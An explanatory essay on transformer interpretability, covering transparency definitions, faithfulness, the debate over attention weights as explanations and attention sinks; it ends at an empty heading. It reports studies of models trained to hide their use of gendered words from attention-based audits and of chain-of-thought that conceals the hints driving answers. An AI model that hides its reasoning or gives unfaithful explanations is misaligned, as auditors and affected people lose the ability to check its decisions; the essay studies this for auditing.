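# What counts as genuine transparency in transformer interpretability methods

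## What a transformer computes and what "transparent" can mean

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most language models are now transformers, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside it (its weights), and nobody decides in advance what those numbers will come to represent.

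Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. In transformers, some internal quantities already look like explanations. The best known is the attention map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly each position in a text draws on each other position. Researchers were publishing such maps by 2019, and that year they began to argue about what the maps mean. Later work tried to break the computation itself into parts, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract human-readable features from models with billions of parameters. People describe all of this as making models more "transparent", but the word covers several different achievements. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a transformer does between input and output.

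### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. The model then replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The residual stream at each position is a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. This vector is hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

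Each layer of the network makes two additions. If h stands for the residual stream, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions. The feed-forward step, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The numbers σ outputs are the network's "neurons". Barez and colleagues note that feed-forward layers often retrieve factual knowledge, while attention layers mainly route and combine what is already in the stream. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 of each.

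After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the system samples the next token from them (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward steps. Researchers can therefore split a logit into contributions from individual components, which is the main reason they find transformers tractable. However, real models also rescale the stream before each step (layer normalisation), so the split is exact only if the analyst holds the rescaling fixed for the given input. Later components also compute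 their contributions from the outputs of earlier ones, so the split can leave out much of the interaction between them.

One term in the sum, the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, is easy to understand on its own. It skips every layer, so the model can only use it to predict the next token from the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Obama" following "Barack". The model needs attention for any prediction that depends on earlier tokens.

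### One sentence through one attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector at every position. With these vectors stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key vector, often 64 or 128. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions, and the score is high when the query at one position matches the key at another. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain the division by √d as a safeguard for training, which stalls if the softmax receives scores that are too extreme. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, so that every row becomes a set of attention weights between 0 and 1 that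 sum to 1. Multiplying by V takes the weighted average of the value vectors. A final output matrix converts that average into an update, which the head adds to the residual stream.

A small example from Elhage and colleagues shows a head at work. Their tokenizer treats " Ralph" with a space in front as one token, but splits "Ralph" without a space into "R" and "alph". In one-layer models they found heads that partly specialise in repairing this split. Take the text

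I saw Ralph. "Ralph!"

and suppose the model has processed everything up to the second "R". Six tokens are available to the head: "I", " saw", " Ralph", the full stop, the opening quotation mark and "R" itself. (A language model of this kind can only attend to the present position and earlier ones.) Suppose further, with invented numbers, that the query at "R" yields a scaled score of 4 with " Ralph", 1 with itself and 0 with the other four tokens. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and four ones, which total 61.3. The attention weight on " Ralph" is therefore 0.89, the weight on "R" is 0.04, and the others get less than 0.02 each. The head's average consists almost entirely of the value vector from " Ralph". The output matrix turns this into an update that raises the logit of "alph".

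The weight of 0.89 shows where the head reads, but not what it copies from there or how the copy affects the prediction. Both of those depend on the value and output matrices. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights can still serve as explanations.

### Features and interventions

The heads and neurons that engineers built need not be the parts that make sense to a person. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. One likely cause is a shortage of space. Elhage and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 neurons for every dimension they can use to pass information on.

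For this reason researchers often study features instead. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes while running) that stands for something a person can describe. For example, adding a particular direction to the residual stream makes a chat model more likely to refuse a request, and removing it makes refusal less likely. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be predictive of its concept and causally relevant to it. They also warn that finding one such direction does not show that it is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

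A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that searches for features automatically. It learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. For example, it might express an activation at the word "Paris" as 0.8 times a "French places" direction plus 0.5 times a "capital cities" direction, with some remainder. A person or another model then names the directions. Some directions may play no causal role in the transformer, which is one reason to combine SAEs with interventions.

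In ablation, the simplest intervention, the researcher removes a component's contribution and observes what changes. In the Ralph example, the researcher would set the head's output to zero and check whether the probability of "alph" falls. Kadem and Zheng also describe mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a dataset instead of zero, because zero may put the rest of the network in a state that never arises in normal use.

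Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes three passes. The researcher runs the model on an original input and stores its activations, runs it on an alternative input, and then repeats the alternative run with one stored activation swapped in. In one example, the original text names Ralph and the alternative names Rupert. If swapping in an attention head's output makes the model favour "alph" over "upert", that output carried information about which name to continue. Patching can give more specific evidence than ablation because it tests what a component transmits as well as whether the prediction depends on it. Both methods have weaknesses, particularly when components can substitute for one another.

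### Senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that machine learning papers routinely claimed interpretability without defining it. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may give useful information about a model without revealing its mechanism. The paper then divided transparency into narrower categories.

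A model is *simulatable* if a person, given the input and parameters, can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This strict standard depends more on a model's size than on its type. A deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs may fail it, while a compact neural network may pass.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Linear models seem to have this property because each weight expresses the strength of an association, but Lipton shows that this interpretation can be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

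*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning procedure. We can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but we have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

The philosopher of science Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, which covers scientific software from climate models to particle physics. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out as a whole. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal the fault.

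The two schemes only partly overlap. Creel thinks structural transparency captures what is best in simulatability and decomposability, but denies that tracing one input to one output is enough for it, because that path may be the simplest in the program. Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the learning procedure, whereas Creel's functional transparency also covers whatever algorithm the system has learned. This second difference matters a great deal for transformers, because the training procedure can be described in a textbook, while the learned algorithm is what interpretability researchers are trying to find.

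Creel also argues that each form can occur without the others, and work on very small transformers supports this general point. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. They multiplied the weight matrices together to express every parameter as a relation between tokens. Each head then acts as a table of three-token patterns, which lists how much an earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the probability of a third. The Ralph pattern is one entry in such a table. The analysis also explains some of the models' mistakes. A head stores its table in two factors, one for where to read and one for what to predict, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

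This model is decomposable in Lipton's terms, and it comes close to functional transparency in Creel's, since Elhage and colleagues report that no "algorithmic mystery" remained. But it is far from simulatable, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, just one of a head's expanded matrices has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, and say there is too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

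Larger models pose the reverse problem. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can record every activation and reproduce every multiplication, which is a considerable degree of run transparency. Creel discusses this situation for image classifiers. An observer with the input and the weights could trace each neuron's response through to the final classification and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Answering those questions takes further analysis, which full access to the weights makes possible.

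Lipton proposed that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, but the field has been slow to adopt this practice. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the counting and the human check covered just 25 of its answers, with 88% agreement, but the gap between them is too wide for this to matter much.

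### Faithfulness and plausibility

Under any definition of transparency, an explanation can fail without its reader noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in a decision with legal consequences.

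An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Human ratings are no better as evidence of faithfulness, since people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models described as "inherently interpretable" and treat that description as a claim that needs proof.

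Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves information out, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Bibal, Cardon and colleagues similarly argue in *Is Attention Explanation?* that if the reader's understanding didn't matter, the most faithful explanation of a black-box model would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment analysis of film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for others.

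This seems right, but a graded notion of faithfulness needs a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left building one to future work. Without a scale, a method's developer can define "sufficiently faithful" however they like. Moshkovitz and colleagues also regard faithfulness as necessary in most cases but insufficient, because an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be useful.

The distinction applies especially to chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The model samples this text one token at a time and takes each token back in as input, so the text influences the answer. But the attention and feed-forward layers also carry information that never appears in the text, and nothing in the architecture forces the two to agree. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured the disagreement in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* by adding misleading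 hints to multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to detect when a hint had influenced the model, and had a larger model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged this. Where the probe detected influence, Llama 3.1 acknowledged the hint in 28.6% of cases and Gemma 2 in 23.1%. The probes were imperfect, with accuracies between 0.83 and 0.91 across the study's tasks, and both models are small by current standards, so these rates may not hold for larger systems trained specifically to reason.

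## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention maps have one advantage over written reasoning because their numbers are part of the calculation that produces the output. For several years, researchers therefore used them as explanations, highlighting the words with the largest weights and taking those words to be responsible for the prediction. In 2019, several groups tested this assumption and reached different conclusions.

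Most of their experiments did not use transformers. The typical model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, keeping a running summary of what it has read. For each word it produces a vector called a hidden state, which holds information about the word and its surroundings. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer uses this average to predict, for example, whether a film review is positive. Each text gets only one set of weights, so there are no heads or layers to choose between when drawing the map, and if attention weights explain any model's predictions, they should explain this model's.

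### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both properties on sentiment analysis, topic classification, diagnosis from hospital records, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

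Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two standard measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the prediction changes without the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the LSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. For a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, and was about 0.65 on IMDb.

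The difference between the two encoders suggests that attention disagrees with gradients and leave-one-out scores because of how an LSTM encodes text. Its hidden state at one word can contain information from anywhere in the text, so a weight on that state is not simply a weight on the word. Noise could also contribute, because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking means little, but it is a weaker explanation. Noise should have affected all of these comparisons, yet gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than with attention on almost every dataset.

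To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the word "waste" received a large weight and the model's output was 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of just 0.006. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output almost the same. For this review, the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. Across the datasets, the search often found weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum their measure allows.

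There were exceptions, such as diagnosing diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, where changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence for this diagnosis, so the model cannot easily rely on other words instead.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test, which asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed, which they called a decision flip. Their main model combined words into sentence vectors before applying attention to the sentences.

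The highest attention weight tended to matter more than a random one. On questions from Yahoo Answers, which the model sorted into ten topics, erasing the highest weight changed the decision and erasing a random weight did not in 8.7% of all cases. The reverse happened in 1.3%, but in 89.6% neither erasure changed the decision. Redundancy probably accounts for some of this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

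Serrano and Smith erased attention weights, starting with the highest, until the model's decision flipped, and compared this order with others. An order based on gradients often needed fewer erasures. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. When a recurrent encoder fed a single attention layer over all the words, they often had to erase the weights on most of the hidden states before the decision flipped. In models without an encoder, decisions flipped much sooner, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better.

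Both papers therefore point to the encoder as a major source of the problem, and later work supports this. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found that attention correlates better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of input words. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) trained encoders to preserve the identity of each word and found that, with one exception, this made adversarial attention harder to find. However, the encoder's mixing of information across words cannot explain why gradients also ranked the hidden states better than attention did. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance, which fits their results better than calling it meaningless.

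### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so their experiment did not show that any trained model would produce such weights. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the model reduces them to a single score, so it is not surprising that many weightings give the same result.

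Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all, by building versions of the model that gave every hidden state the same weight. They compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news classification task. They excluded both news datasets from their later tests because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The news result is a serious problem for the shuffling experiment, because a model that works equally well with uniform weights will often work with shuffled ones too.

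They next trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely among these ordinary models, which made the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the weights were fairly stable.

They then trained an adversary properly. The new model had to match the original model's predictions on every text while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. Its training loss was

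TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for predictions, α for attention weights, a for the adversary and b for the original model. TVD measures the difference between predictions, KL measures the difference between sets of weights, and λ controls how much the second difference counts.

This largely worked. On IMDb, one adversary scored 0.906, about the same as the original model, with an average divergence between the two sets of weights of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Pushing the divergence to 0.691 reduced the score to 0.888. On SST, the weights could change almost freely with little loss in score. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on several tasks, but less easy than the earlier experiment had suggested. The result may not extend to every task, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*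 (2022) found that the same method did not produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most favourable evidence for attention came from testing whether the weights help a different model. They trained a small network that sees each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives its F1 scores.

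| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the small network more than the weights that network learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. This is good evidence that ordinary training does not produce arbitrary attention, but weaker evidence that attention explains the LSTM's predictions. Weights can identify words that are useful for a task in general without identifying the words a particular model used.

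The adversary's poor scores are also ambiguous. Suppose the adversary had copied information about the word "brilliant" into the hidden state of the next word, "and", and then attended to "and". Its weights would be useless to a network that receives only the word "and", but would correctly show which hidden state the adversary had used.

### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that models can learn to do this. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as gender pronouns, and added a penalty to the training loss:

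−λ log(1 − s)

where s is the total attention weight on those words. If s is 0.9, the penalty is about 2.3λ, and if s is 0.01, it is only about 0.01λ. The model can thus reduce its loss by moving attention away from the impermissible words, whether or not it stops using them.

The tasks made it possible to tell whether the model had stopped using the words it was penalised for attending to. In one, the model had to identify the gender of the subject of a biography, and the correct labels came entirely from the pronouns. BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, scored 100% with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. Ordinary training put 80.8% of the relevant attention on pronouns. With the penalty, this fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. The model must still have been using the pronouns, although its attention map showed almost no attention to them. A stricter version, which penalised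 the highest attention from any single head in case an auditor checked the heads one by one, gave nearly the same result.

Pruthi and colleagues identified some of the ways the simpler models used pronouns despite giving them little attention. In the LSTM, information about the pronouns had passed into neighbouring hidden states. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the model still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. A model with no encoder could not move information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead learned larger vectors for the pronouns, which still had an effect when multiplied by a small attention weight.

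The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task that added an irrelevant sentence to each review, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% when training pushed its attention away from the review. BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

A small study tested whether people would notice that attention maps had been manipulated. Three graduate students looked at maps from LSTMs that classified people as surgeons or physicians, partly by gender. With ordinary maps, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated maps, they judged that gender had influenced none. They also rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. Three participants are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but since all three were, the risk is hard to dismiss.

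Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results do not show that ordinary attention maps are misleading. They matter most for audits, because the developer who supplies the map may also have designed the training. The results also address part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the first adversarial experiment, because these models computed the misleading weights themselves.

### Why the weights need not be unique

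The experiments found alternative weights by searching for them, but some alternatives follow from simple algebra. Suppose that an attention head reads three tokens with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If it gives the tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, its output is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

If the head gives the three tokens weights of 0, 0 and 1, the output is also (0.5, 0.5). Any mixture of these two weightings gives the same output. The third token appears to matter least with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and most with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The head passes on the same vector in both cases, so the rest of the model's computation is the same, including the prediction.

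This example depends on the coincidence that the third value lies exactly halfway between the other two. If it lay off the line between them, only one set of weights could produce a given output. But Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when the text is long enough, other sets of weights can produce the same output without any such coincidence.

Let a be a row of n attention weights, one for each token, and let V be the matrix whose n rows are the value vectors, each of length d. The head's average is aV. Now suppose that a row u satisfies uV = 0. Then

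(a + u)V = aV + uV = aV

so adding u to the weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must still sum to 1, which means that the entries of u must sum to 0. These requirements give d + 1 equations in n unknowns, so there are at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. None of the new weights may be negative, but softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is always possible.

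Each head in BERT has a dimension of 64, so alternative weights exist for any text longer than 65 tokens. With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent ways to change the weights. For the six tokens of the earlier "Ralph" example, a head of this size would normally allow no alternatives.

The proof shows that alternative weightings exist, but not that they differ much from the original. If a head gives almost all its weight to one token, the other weights are already near zero and can't fall much further, so every alternative may resemble the original. It is also unclear which alternatives should count. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts a weighting only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it. This restriction is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no model had computed.

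Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention* to get around the problem. It removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and become less similar as texts get longer. This difference can change how an attention map is interpreted. In BERT's middle layers, for example, ordinary attention is strongest on the marker that separates two sentences, but effective attention doesn't have this peak.

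However, effective attention keeps only what equivalent weightings have in common and discards the information about which one the head used. In the three-token example, it assigns one third to each token for every weighting, including the one that gives the third token a weight of zero. It can also produce negative weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, "efficient attention", that keeps the weights a valid probability distribution, but any method that gives the same answer for all equivalent weightings also loses the information about which one the head used.

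### What non-uniqueness proves

Even if many weightings give the same output, the actual weights may still explain it. A bill of £10 is consistent with many baskets of shopping, but the receipt still lists what the customer bought. Similarly, researchers can record the attention weights directly instead of inferring them from the head's output, so the existence of other possible weights does not make the record false.

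Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. Jain and Wallace had also acknowledged that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, though they thought a model should then highlight all of them.

Non-uniqueness rules out the stronger claim that the model gave this answer *because* it attended to these tokens rather than others, since the answer would have been the same if the head had used one of the alternative weightings. Readers of attention maps often have this claim in mind. Someone who sees "waste" highlighted in a negative review is likely to assume that the model would have rated the review less negative if it had attended to something else.

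Even when the weights are unique, they describe only one step of the computation. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what the weights leave out for a simple text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output. They compared attention with gradients and LIME, which are both post-hoc methods in Lipton's sense. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

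For a model with a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to token t is

αₜ [ W_vᵀwᵀ + (w(vₜ − v̄)/√d) W_kᵀq ]

Here αₜ is the token's attention weight, vₜ is its value vector, v̄ is the weighted average of all the value vectors, and w holds the weights of the final layer. W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, and q is the query. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the token receives, which matters only if vₜ differs from v̄. The attention weight multiplies both terms but does not determine their size or sign.

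LIME gives a different result. For long texts in which every word is different, its score for a word is approximately

(3/2) w(αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

where αₕ and vₕ are the attention weight and value of the placeholder that LIME substitutes for a deleted word. The score therefore compares the word's contribution with the contribution of its replacement.

Both formulas include the final layer, which an attention map leaves out. Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and the final layer converts its value vector into a score of +0.1, while another word has a weight of 0.2 and a score of −2. Their contributions to the output are +0.06 and −0.4. The attention map would highlight the first word, but the second has more influence and pushes the prediction in the opposite direction. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against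 it. In one of Lopardo and colleagues' examples, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods provide more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their formulas support this for the model they studied, which lacks the repeated layers and feed-forward steps of a real transformer. But the formulas do not establish gradients or LIME as ground truth. Gradient methods can give conflicting results, and a LIME score depends on the choice of placeholder. Attention weights show how a head combined its inputs, gradients show the effect of small changes, and LIME estimates the effect of deleting words. Because these methods measure different things, disagreement between them, including the low correlations reported in 2019, does not by itself show which one is wrong.

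### From recurrent networks to transformers

The proof about non-unique weights applies directly to transformers, and the deception experiments included a transformer. The other 2019 results are less certain to apply. Serrano and Smith did not test attention layers with several heads and warned that these might behave differently. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also points out that the early studies mostly concerned classification, whereas current language models generate text.

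Still, attention maps may be harder to interpret in transformers. An LSTM classifier mixes information between words before its one attention layer, while a transformer mixes it again at every layer. The number of maps is also a problem. In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk given four years after their opposing papers, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) estimated that a language model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a 100-token input. Anyone who wants a single heat map has to decide which patterns to include and how to combine them, and different choices may highlight different words.

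In the talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both papers had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that the value of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They thought that attention in LSTMs could be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They acknowledged that some of the evidence was open to interpretation. On one dataset, the trained adversary's predictions worsened quickly as its weights moved away from the original ones, which suggests that the weights matter. But the changes in prediction were small and the variation between random seeds was large, which suggests that the weights don't matter.

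They were more sceptical about transformers, saying that attention was "no longer very useful" for explaining individual predictions but remained important for understanding how these models work. This distinction is reasonable because researchers studying a mechanism can examine one head over many inputs and test their hypothesis with interventions, while a heat map for a single prediction usually comes with no such test.

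Newer work suggests that attention weights can also help explain individual outputs if researchers calibrate them first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trained a model to predict, from a language model's attention weights, how its output would change if part of the input were missing. The predictions were about as good as those of a method that needs much more computation and carries out many deletions for each new example. This shows that attention weights contain causal information, but the method had to learn from deletions how to use it, and it does not account for interactions between tokens.

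### Where a head read and why the model answered

An attention map is an exact record of where a head read in a particular run, which provides a modest form of what Creel calls run transparency. In later layers, even inferring which word's information the head read requires further evidence, because the vector at a position may contain information from many other words.

Supporting a claim about why the model gave its answer requires an intervention. When an attention map highlights "waste", a researcher can delete the word or patch in the activation from a different review and see whether the prediction changes. The map is useful because it suggests what to test. In some cases, such as the positive diabetes diagnoses, the test may confirm that the highlighted words affect the prediction.

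Attention maps are particularly weak evidence that a model did *not* use something. Pruthi and colleagues' classifiers depended on gender while giving gendered words almost no attention. An auditor checking whether a hiring model uses gender should therefore change the gendered words in each application and count how many decisions change, even if those words receive little attention.

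## What an attention map leaves out

Deleting a word can show whether it mattered, but each deletion needs another run of the model and reveals little about the steps between input and prediction. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the attention map, mostly using other quantities from the same run. The map describes only half of each head, the queries and keys, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit. It leaves out the values and output matrix, or OV circuit. It also covers only one layer and doesn't show how that layer's attention affects the prediction.

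### How much a head moves

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on position j, xⱼ is the vector at that position, and f applies the value and output matrices. The attention map displays α and ignores f(xⱼ). Their correction is to display ‖αf(x)‖, the length (or norm) of the vector that each position adds to the sum.

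Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9, and that token's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1. Another token gets a weight of 0.1, but its vector has a norm of 5. Their contributions have norms of 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with far less attention contributes over five times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that the marker separating two paragraphs received heavy attention but contributed little. Its attention weight and the norm (length) of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to it strongly tended to get a short vector from it. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the attention weights did not reflect this difference.

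The separator is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives heavy attention from many others but carries little meaning. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the sink is usually the first token in language models and often a patch of background in image models. One reason for sinks is that softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something. Attending to a position with a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) studied five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. In each, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times the median length for the same head.

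But a short vector can still have an effect, and norms can mislead too, because they ignore direction. If two weighted vectors are (3, 0) and (−2, 0), their norms are 3 and 2, but the second cancels most of the first and the sum is just (1, 0). Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by multiplying three factors:

attention weight × (norm of the token's vector ÷ norm of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

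The results sum to 1 and can be negative, as in the example, where they are 3 and −2. For Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, the attention weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in this measure. Adding the norm raised that to 58%, and adding the direction instead of the norm raised it to 83%.

These percentages only describe the quantities that make up the measure, so Cunningham and Cirone also tested it by intervention. In four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, they zeroed the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens. This damaged the models' predictions more when tokens were ranked by contribution weight than when they were ranked by attention or norm. They left sinks out of this test and studied them separately. In Llama, the sink's vector tends to point slightly away from those of other tokens, and shrinking it towards zero made predictions steadily worse. The sink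 therefore seems to cancel part of what the other tokens contribute.

Some sinks have value vectors of normal length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in the image transformer DINOv2. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had vectors of normal length and sent roughly the same information to every position. Both kinds produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. In their interventions on image transformers, zeroing the short vectors made little difference to the final representations, but removing the contribution of the normal-length ones did make a difference. The result for short vectors differs from the one for Llama, so they may matter in some models and not in others.

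### Tracing attention back to the words

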